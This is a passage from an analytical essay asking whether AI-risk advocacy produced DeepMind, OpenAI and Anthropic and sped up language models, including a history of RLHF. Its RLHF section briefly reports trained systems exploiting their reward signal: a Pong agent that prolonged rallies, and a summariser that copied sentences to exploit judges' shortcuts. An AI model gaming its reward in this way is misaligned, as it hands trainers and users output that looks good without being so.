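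These figures show that safety became well funded, but it diverted money from AI ethics only if some of that money would otherwise have gone there. Advocates reply that most of it would not have, which is plausible for the largest donors. Open Philanthropy chose its causes by effective altruist reasoning, so without AI risk it would probably have spent more on its other causes. Musk gave because he feared superintelligence, and some of his money went to subjects that ethics scholars care about, such as the economics of automation.

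The reply is weaker for funders that support many kinds of research, such as the Leverhulme Trust, which helped pay for Russell's centre, and the US National Science Foundation. Ethics researchers can compete for money from these funders, so a grant for safety may well mean one fewer for them. The grant records don't show who would otherwise have won this money. The claim that safety took money from ethics will remain unproven until someone compares what these funders spent on fairness and accountability before and after they took up safety.

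New funding can also shift authority from one group of experts to another without taking money or jobs from the first. Suppose a country has 100 experts on AI's present harms and 20 on catastrophic risk, and new donors pay for another 180 of the latter. An official who consults one of these experts at random now has a two-in-three chance of meeting someone who works on catastrophic risk, up from one in six. This explanation fits what Ahmed and colleagues describe better than diverted grants do.

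### Warnings as advertising

*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, makes the strongest version of the advertising claim. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for ever more computing power. It says warnings of extinction often have the same effect, because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race with China. It doesn't say that the advocates intended this. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient danger for a company to worry about, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Rules about workers or data could cost the company money now.

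Hoes and Gilardi's experiments offer some support. The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. So warnings make AI seem more powerful, at least as a threat, but this doesn't show that they help sell it. A warning that future AI might kill people would attract few chatbot subscribers, but an investor may hear it as a forecast of enormous returns. Altman's statement that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind raise money is evidence that this happened at least once.

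The companies did not always treat the warnings as good publicity. According to a former employee, DeepMind told researchers to dismiss existential risk as science fiction. A company may gain from funding safety research, but it would lose from a pause in development, which some advocates now demand. Gebru is unimpressed by such demands because Musk signed the pause letter and then announced an AI company. Musk may have been insincere, but a pause would still have hurt the leading labs.

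AI Now's case also rests partly on the view that the technology is much weaker than the warnings imply. AI Now cites a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This view is less convincing now that Anthropic's models write most of the company's own code. But an accurate warning can still attract investors, perhaps more than a false one would.

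## Would DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have existed anyway?

People who credit or blame the advocates for the AI race usually have DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Each lab had founders who took the danger of superintelligence seriously, and each raised early money from people who shared that worry. These links are easy to find, but it is much harder to say whether similar labs would have appeared if nobody had been worried.

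The answer also depends on the time period considered. Suppose that each year there was a one in four chance that somebody would start a lab like OpenAI. A new rival to Google would then have been 94 percent likely within ten years, which most people would call inevitable. But the average wait would have been about four years, which is a long time in AI development. The transformer, for example, did not exist four years before GPT-3.

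If the advocates made the difference, their warnings should have come before the founders' decisions, there should be documents connecting the two, and nobody else should have been about to start a similar lab. The three labs differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, four years before *Superintelligence* came out, so the campaign of 2014–2020 can't have caused its founding. DeepMind's founding is evidence about the influence of the smaller circle around Yudkowsky from which that campaign grew.

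Legg was the link to that circle. He was worried about AI and wanted to build it anyway. In 2011 he gave the forum LessWrong an interview that NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes as very candid about the risks. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance that badly made AI would wipe people out at maybe 5 percent, maybe 50. That December he repeated his forecast that human-level AI would most likely arrive in 2025, with a mean estimate of 2028.

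DeepMind found its first investor, Thiel, at the Singularity Summit, a conference that he funded and Yudkowsky's institute ran. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), tells the usual story, in which Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. 1843's *DeepMind and Google* reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and that his lecture was an excuse to get one minute with Thiel, which makes the meeting sound less like luck. Someone that determined would probably have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help. The conference may have mattered more, because it brought together the few rich people who took AGI seriously when hardly any ordinary investor did.

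Thiel did not invest out of fear of AI. In 2009 he had told the same conference that his biggest worry was that the singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. According to another *Book review* of Mallaby, on the forum GreaterWrong, he was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because almost nobody else would. By late 2012 he had stopped backing it because he found it too expensive and too mainstream.

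Two other early investors in DeepMind were afraid of AI. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans* (2011), a physicist's blog post, describes Tallinn telling a conference in Copenhagen that he had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and that he feared it would wipe them out. He still invested in DeepMind. Musk bought a small stake and later said he wanted to keep an eye on AI rather than make a profit. He bragged about the investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page and so, surely without meaning to, helped bring DeepMind to the attention of Google, which bought it in 2014.

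Without this circle, a DeepMind founded in 2013 could probably still have raised money from people who had never heard of Yudkowsky. Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since his doctorate in neuroscience, and money for neural networks was no longer scarce after AlexNet won its contest in 2012. By early 2014 Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered the most, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Still, a DeepMind founded in 2013 would have started three years late, without the Atari results that made it famous, and its founders might have taken jobs at Google instead. I'd guess the early circle brought DeepMind forward by two or three years, mostly through enthusiasm for AGI rather than warnings about it.

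### Why Altman and Musk started OpenAI

OpenAI's founders later fell out and went to court, which is why their emails are public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails released through the lawsuit and those that OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence. Both sides had reasons to be selective about what they released, but nobody writing in 2015 knew there would be a lawsuit, so the early emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than anything they have said since.

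Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* to his followers in 2014. Altman's link to the advocates is very well documented. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he praised the book in a blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a second post, he thanked the people who had commented on his drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

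Three months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to suggest "a Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked. Ngo treats this email as the central example of people deciding that AI was inevitable and then building it. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk, Gates, Moskovitz, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Altman would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

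The June email also mentions a letter about regulating AI. Altman wanted to hold it back until the lab was under way, when he thought more people would support it, and he offered to leave Musk's name off. Both men believed that AI might end humanity, but they decided to start building it before asking governments to restrain it.

The order of events is less clear for both Altman and Musk. In February 2014, before Bostrom's book appeared, Altman was already telling people that AI was the trend they were most likely to be ignoring. Musk's worry also predated the book. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that Musk told Hassabis a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if AI went wrong, and that Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. So Musk heard at least one warning from someone building the technology, and Bostrom's book probably strengthened his existing concern.

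The emails contain far more about Google than about Bostrom. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April an aide passed on Zuckerberg's remark that such fears were "hysterical". Musk replied that AI was a double-edged sword and that no single company or person should control it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI".

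Hassabis had wanted the best researchers to work together on one project, which could be careful because it had no rivals. According to the GreaterWrong review, Mallaby writes that believers in this "singleton" vision saw OpenAI's founding as the Fall. Hassabis also had a more personal grievance. He had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to a meeting at SpaceX about DeepMind's safety, and felt they had used what they heard there to set up a competitor.

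Both positions follow from Bostrom's argument about a decisive strategic advantage. If the first superintelligence can dominate the world, people will favor a single careful project if they trust those running it, and will want a second project if they don't. Musk's distrust was also partly personal. He turned against Hassabis in 2014, after DeepMind chose Google's offer over his own, and used to call him an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Musk might have started an AI lab out of pride after losing the bid. But he had also presented the bid as a way to protect humanity, so it is hard to separate his pride from his concern about AI risk.

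Musk's money mattered a great deal. Brockman's draft announcement mentioned $100 million, but Musk wanted to say $1 billion so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He eventually gave at least $38 million. His donations and Open Philanthropy's grant made up about half of the donations OpenAI received, and both donors gave out of fear of AI.

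### Why the researchers came

Fear of superintelligence explains less fully why the researchers joined. Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the research community, and Musk wrote that its whole point was "to attract top talent". The announcement was mainly about benefiting humanity and preventing a few people from controlling AI, with little about catastrophe.

The founding researchers' pay gives some idea of how much they valued the mission. OpenAI gave each of them $275,000 a year and a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups, a package Brockman valued at a little over half a million dollars. Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire, earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. John Schulman, another founder, gave up little or nothing, since his offer from DeepMind was only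 $250,000. For those who could earn more elsewhere, the mission, the freedom or the company of other good researchers had to make up the difference. On the day of the launch, after hearing that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, Altman reported that the team felt DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. But to a researcher in 2015, the right thing could easily have meant publishing one's work and not making money for Google.

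These offers are also the best available evidence of what the researchers would have done without OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, Zaremba could have gone to Facebook and Schulman to DeepMind. They would have kept working on neural networks, with many more chips, at companies that already had large AI groups.

Openness, which gave OpenAI its name, was partly a recruiting tool. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing AI research would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Sutskever replied the same morning. He agreed that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He therefore expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share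 the science", although sharing it was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The public heard much less about this plan than about OpenAI's openness.

### Who welcomed OpenAI, and who objected

Many advocates welcomed the creation of OpenAI. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) treats the founding of this nonprofit, with its mission to benefit humanity, as one of the signs that the AI safety movement was making progress. Tegmark had some reason to think well of Musk's new project, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute its largest donation. But others supported OpenAI too, and Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017.

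The best-known objection at the time came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was popular among the advocates. He published "Should AI Be Open?" six days after the launch, and the unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to it. Alexander noted that Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which nobody wants to be open source. He argued that if a careful team and a careless one have the same code, the careless team will finish first because it skips the precautions. Openness protects people from a single owner with too much power, but Alexander thought such an owner would be the greater danger only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. Bostrom made a similar point to *Wired* in 2016, saying that nobody should give everyone a button that could do bad things to the world.

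Alexander and Bostrom objected mainly to giving the technology away. In 2021, Yudkowsky complained instead that a second lab had turned AI into a contest over ownership. OpenAI could not answer that complaint by publishing less. When it became more secretive, it addressed Alexander's objection but had even more reason to compete.

The movement cannot easily disown OpenAI. Its members commented on Altman's essays before the launch, and afterwards they gave him money, praised him and provided a board member. The most prominent early criticism was of a policy that the founders already intended to drop.

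### What *Musk v. Altman* added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking what his lawyer called "a charity whose mission was the safe, open development of artificial intelligence" and turning it into a business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

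Musk talked about the risks anyway. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future, according to Eva Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). By Musk's account, reported in Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also claimed to have met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI.

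Musk may well be telling the truth about Page, but the insult can't be why he began to worry. He dated that conversation to 2015, but he had already recommended Bostrom's book and tried to buy DeepMind in 2014. He also needed the jury to believe that he had founded a charity to keep people safe. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had lost a power struggle and now ran a competing, for-profit AI company.

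The documents from 2017 are more useful than the testimony, since they are mostly about money and power. That September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that "absolute control is extremely important to you" and asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Brockman wrote in his private notes that month, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). In another entry he called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

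Wanting a billion dollars doesn't rule out a sincere concern for safety. In 2018 Brockman urged Musk to put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". His notes date from two years after the founding, when a successful lab was much easier to imagine, so they don't show whether he would have joined in 2015 if nobody had warned him about AI.

Donors who feared AI could help start a lab, but they could not afford to keep it a nonprofit once it had decided to compete on scale. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, reported Altman as saying that OpenAI's move towards a for-profit company had "irked" Karnofsky. Karnofsky had possibly offered more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, though he had made no firm commitment, and Altman mentioned $100 million. Sutskever had recently estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than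 $10 billion. Even if it cost only half that, $100 million would have covered 2 percent of it.

The verdict of 18 May 2026 settled none of this, because the jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026).

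### Anthropic

Of the three labs, I find Anthropic the hardest to imagine without AI-risk advocacy. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. The colleagues included Tom Brown, lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's best-known research on scaling.

In interviews since then, Dario Amodei has described a group inside OpenAI who believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe. He denies that the group left because of Microsoft's investment. He says it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. This suggests that distrust of OpenAI's leaders mattered as much as any particular safety policy, and Brockman and Sutskever's letter shows that such distrust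 went back at least three years.

Anthropic's founders had close ties to the advocates. Dario Amodei had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's grants, and Daniela Amodei was married to Karnofsky. Tallinn led the first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz took part, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who did not belong to the advocates' movement. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022. A company with no product, whose founders said they wanted to study safety, would probably have found it harder to raise its first $124 million from investors who had never thought about the subject.

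But there would still have been competition without Anthropic. Its founders knew how to build large language models, which were about to become extremely valuable. If they had not cared about safety, they could have stayed at OpenAI and made it stronger, or started an ordinary company, as others did. One of the inventors of the transformer co-founded Cohere in 2019, another co-founded Character.AI in 2021, and Suleyman left Google to start Inflection in 2022. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and Google had rehired Character.AI's founders. Commercial motives were enough to start such companies, but these two did not last as competitors.

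Anthropic may also have sped up its rivals without releasing anything. In Mallaby's account, OpenAI launched ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot, which it was holding back. If that is right, Anthropic affected the race partly by existing, and its founders' caution could not prevent this.

The three cases are also connected. Musk backed OpenAI because he distrusted Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they no longer wanted to follow its leaders. Musk started a fourth lab, xAI, in 2023 after losing his influence over OpenAI. If the advocates caused OpenAI, they also bear some responsibility for the labs that followed from it, but the whole series can be explained by ordinary rivalry if Google would have provoked a challenger anyway.

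### Labs whose founders weren't afraid

Many serious AI labs began for reasons unrelated to fear of superintelligence. Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado started Google Brain in 2011. Ng, who later ran AI research at Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Facebook opened its AI lab in 2013 under LeCun. Hinton, who joined Google that year, did expect political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked him why he did the research anyway, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

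The AI labs at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu are the best evidence that Google would have had competitors without OpenAI. In 2015 all three were competing to hire the same few hundred specialists, and they had the money to continue. Altman and Musk added an independent organisation that openly aimed at AGI. Among the large companies, only Google was then doing so, through DeepMind.

Mistral and DeepSeek are limited evidence about whether the earlier labs would have existed anyway. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Its head, Arthur Mensch, has compared talk of AGI to talk of God and believes in neither. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund the same year. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, wants to build AGI but talks more about curiosity than danger. The two labs show that people didn't need to fear AI to want to build it once ChatGPT had revealed an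 enormous market, but not what investors would have done in 2015, before that market was visible.

The GreaterWrong reviewer, who is less sure than Mallaby that a race was inevitable, regards China as mostly an excuse for a competition that people wanted for worse reasons. Some people think instead that rivalry with China would have produced a race whatever the Americans did. The published emails support the reviewer's view in the case of OpenAI's founding. Musk first raised China in them in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about Beijing's plans for AI and suggested it was "maybe another reason to change course". By then OpenAI was a year and a half old and its founders were already discussing a for-profit company.

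### Would anyone else have pushed as hard?

A rival lab can exist without changing much. OpenAI's importance comes from how much of its effort it put into scale, and in 2017 it looked badly placed to do this. It had 600 graphics processors, while Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000.

He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially after that. In June he told Musk that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wrote that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. His other forecasts in that email were too optimistic, including one that robotics would be completely solved within three years. But someone with these beliefs will spend money that a manager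 responsible for search results would rather save. Google had over 160 times as many processors, but its managers saw less reason to put so many of them into one enormous model. DeepMind did want AGI, but the GreaterWrong reviewer thinks that around 2019 it underestimated how much scale alone could achieve.

Google lacked the conviction that AGI was near, which people can hold without fearing AGI. The advocates spread the conviction and the fear together, so their influence on OpenAI's spending may have had little to do with their warnings. A purely enthusiastic version of Bostrom's book might have had the same effect on Sutskever, though probably not on Musk, who said he funded OpenAI because he was afraid of who would win.

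Without the advocates, I think Altman might still have set up an AI lab at Y Combinator, given his earlier interest. It would probably have been smaller, since the $1 billion promise depended on Musk, and it might not have hired Sutskever. Musk says he recruited Sutskever and lost his friendship with Page over it. Without OpenAI, the field would still have reached large language models, probably a year or two later. The expected delay is somewhat shorter than that because Altman might have built an equivalent lab without Musk.

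Even Musk, OpenAI's main donor, did not think its success was inevitable. He stopped funding it after his partners refused to give him control. In an email of 26 December 2018, included in the exhibits published by Tech Emails, he put OpenAI's probability of being relevant at zero and wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis". He told the lab to raise billions of dollars a year immediately or forget it. Altman announced a for-profit arm the following March and had $1 billion from Microsoft by July. Microsoft was not an AI-risk donor, and it had already sold OpenAI cheap computing power in 2016. But the advocates' circle had paid for enough of the early work to give Microsoft something to invest in.

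## Did safety research speed up language models and ChatGPT?

Several of the projects that safety researchers worked on at the labs ended up in products. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Researchers who feared that machines would pursue the wrong goals developed it to teach them the right ones, and it also made chatbots much more pleasant to use. Some of the same people helped build the large models that those chatbots needed.

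Advocacy deserves credit or blame for safety research's effect on language models only where it drew the researchers in. It reached the most influential of them, Paul Christiano, early. According to *What just happened?*, he had been active on the forum LessWrong since 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013. The 2014–2020 campaign therefore didn't recruit him, though donors who feared AI helped fund OpenAI, where he did the work that affected language models.

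### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. A video game comes with its own score, but a summary or a polite answer does not, and a formula that a programmer invents for the purpose often rewards the wrong thing. RLHF gets the score from people's choices instead:

1. The system produces two or more outputs, and a person picks the best.
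2. Researchers fit a second network, the reward model, to many such choices, so that it gives higher scores to the outputs people prefer.
3. The system trains against the reward model and learns to produce outputs that score highly.

The researchers can then collect comparisons of the improved system's outputs and repeat the process. The reward model makes this practical because, after training on thousands of human choices, it can score millions of outputs by itself.

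Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links scores to choices. If the model gives outputs *A* and *B* the scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), the predicted chance that a person prefers *A* is

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = exp *r*(*A*) / (exp *r*(*A*) + exp *r*(*B*)).

The predicted chance that one output is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50 percent chance. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this rule in 1952, and chess ratings use a similar one. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

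### The 2017 experiment

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg. They gave a safety reason for the work, that a machine's objective might not match what people want, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among other sources for this worry.

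Most of the tasks had a true score, which the researchers hid from the system and used to check its progress. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked closer to a short description of the task. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. On eight robot tasks, 700 choices were enough for the system to do nearly as well as one trained on the true score.

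The system used 5,500 choices for each of the seven Atari games. It improved a lot at most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. At Enduro, a driving game, it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, while the game's score rewarded only overtaking them.

The most famous result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip. Nobody knew how to write a formula that would reward a backflip, but the researchers could recognise a good attempt, and they taught the robot with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They also found the kind of failure that worried them. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model could learn only part of what people wanted. One Pong player trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very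 long rallies.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an AI to play one Atari game cost only about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, $36 in labour. Christiano has since written that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

Reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings was not new when the 2017 paper appeared. The paper lists ten studies of it from 2011 to 2016, and describes its own method as the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Riad Akrour and others. Its contribution was to make the approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. Somebody else would very likely have done this eventually, so the paper's effect depends on how many years it saved.

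### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to try language next. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who would soon create the first GPT, helped him with a prototype. It used an older kind of network than the transformer and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was even more convinced that safety researchers should work on language. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build tools for training and adjusting large language models while colleagues were building GPT-2.

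*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results. The team used 5,000 comparisons to teach a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's in 86 to 88 percent of cases. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the judges checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and that the model had learned to exploit this.

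In that project, the researchers penalized the model when its output became too unlike what the original model would have written, a refinement that became standard. Without this penalty, a model can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. The researchers also released code and a smaller trained model, so other groups could copy the method.

Other groups were already doing similar work. Ziegler and colleagues cite one that was using human judgements to train a summariser at the same time, and others that had used them for translation and conversation. The Ziegler group's work stood out for its scale and for treating summarisation as a test of a general method. This supports Christiano's view that people would have invented RLHF for language anyway, though it doesn't show when anyone would have tried it on a model the size of GPT-3.

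Irving left for DeepMind in 2019 and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), applied the same three steps to Reddit posts. Christiano recalls that by then the method seemed ready for use in products. Even Yudkowsky approved of this paper. A commenter on *What just happened?* quotes him as being happy that the team had realised the method "breaks down if you load it too much", and had measured how much. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence. It moved him some way from thinking the work had predictably gone wrong towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet.

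Some of the team then applied the method to GPT-3 for OpenAI's customers, under Ryan Lowe and later Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind. They called the result InstructGPT. John Schulman's group was meanwhile training GPT models to answer questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* (2021) thanks Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that this was alignment research because models that could look things up would be more honest. The argument helped attract several researchers who cared about alignment. A colleague on the reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that it was obviously a poor argument.

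Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. Someone close to the team at the time described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web," meaning that OpenAI kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but left out the browsing, which was unreliable.

### What InstructGPT's results show

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the best measurements of what RLHF added to a large language model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. They trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples and called the result the supervised model. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of thousands of other requests. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the supervised model to produce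 answers that the reward model scored highly.

Ouyang and colleagues' best-known finding is that people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. *What just happened?* cites this against Christiano, who thinks that imitating good examples would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. But Ngo mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had already had supervised training. The small InstructGPT beat the original GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3's prompt included examples. The supervised model appears in the same chart only because Ouyang and colleagues compared all the other models with it. The result therefore shows the combined effect of imitation and RLHF.

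InstructGPT won 85 percent of its comparisons with the original GPT-3 and 73.4 percent of those with the supervised model. Under the preference formula, these win rates correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 1.0 points, so RLHF accounts for a little over half of the improvement and imitation for the rest. This is only a rough guide. InstructGPT also won 71 percent of its comparisons with GPT-3 given a good prompt, which implies that a good prompt improves GPT-3 about as much as the supervised training does, but the contractors' judgements overall put the supervised model ahead.

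Beth Barnes has objected that a model trained on contractors' preferences will naturally do well when the same contractors judge it. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by hiring a second group of contractors who had produced none of the training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did.

InstructGPT was somewhat safer than GPT-3 as well as more helpful. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But it usually complied with harmful requests, and when researchers told it to be offensive, its output was much more offensive than GPT-3's. During training, the researchers had put helpfulness to the user first and left the difficult question of when the model should refuse for later.

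The supervised training and RLHF together took less than 2 percent of the computing OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, not counting experiments and labour. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that improving alignment was a better investment than training a larger model, at least for OpenAI's customers. They welcomed this on safety grounds. If training a model to do what people want also made it worse at other tasks, which they called an "alignment tax", companies might skip that training. Companies will adopt a safety method that helps sell their products, but those sales will also bring more money and competitors into AI.

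### Who made the models bigger

RLHF needed a capable model, and people who worried about AI also played a large part in developing one. After Radford and Sutskever built the first GPT, Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, pushed to scale it up. He told Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving agreed. He told Sebastian Mallaby that after struggling to get language models to follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger".

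Mallaby's history of DeepMind names Christiano, Amodei and Irving as people whose aggressive scaling started the race, but Christiano reportedly told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2. OpenAI released that model in stages because it feared misuse. For GPT-3, Amodei led an effort to train on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, while in 2017 OpenAI had owned only 600 graphics processors. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, so safety research was one of several reasons for the effort.

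Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have built larger models, because Sutskever already believed strongly in computing power. But it might have taken longer or used less of its hardware, and fewer people who worried about AI would have joined the effort. In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano wrote that "the big argument for negative impact" was safety researchers' involvement in training language models rather than their work on human feedback.

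The evidence about the scaling laws is less clear. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI, with Amodei as senior author, showed in a paper that language models improve smoothly as they get more parameters, data and computing. Baidu's researchers had found this earlier, but according to Ngo the OpenAI paper did a lot to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. Ngo first cited it as an example of Amodei's unwillingness to withhold research that would speed up AI. Then one reader pointed to evidence that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, explaining that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position on the team. He still found it odd that a paper would be published against the wishes of the team's leader.

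### Gopher, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant

Irving took both halves of this work to DeepMind. Hassabis doubted that a system could get very far on language alone, because words would have no connection to the physical world. In Mallaby's account, Irving answered that the people who wrote the words had lived in that world, so their knowledge of it was already in the text. He also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not say so openly, but he urged his new colleagues to catch up.

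In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. While others took over the scaling, Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The 2022 Sparrow paper presents it as work on alignment. Hassabis later said he had expected RLHF to fail because it "seemed too easy", and that nobody could have made a real chatbot without it. Ngo considers Sparrow important for Gemini, which Google now sells.

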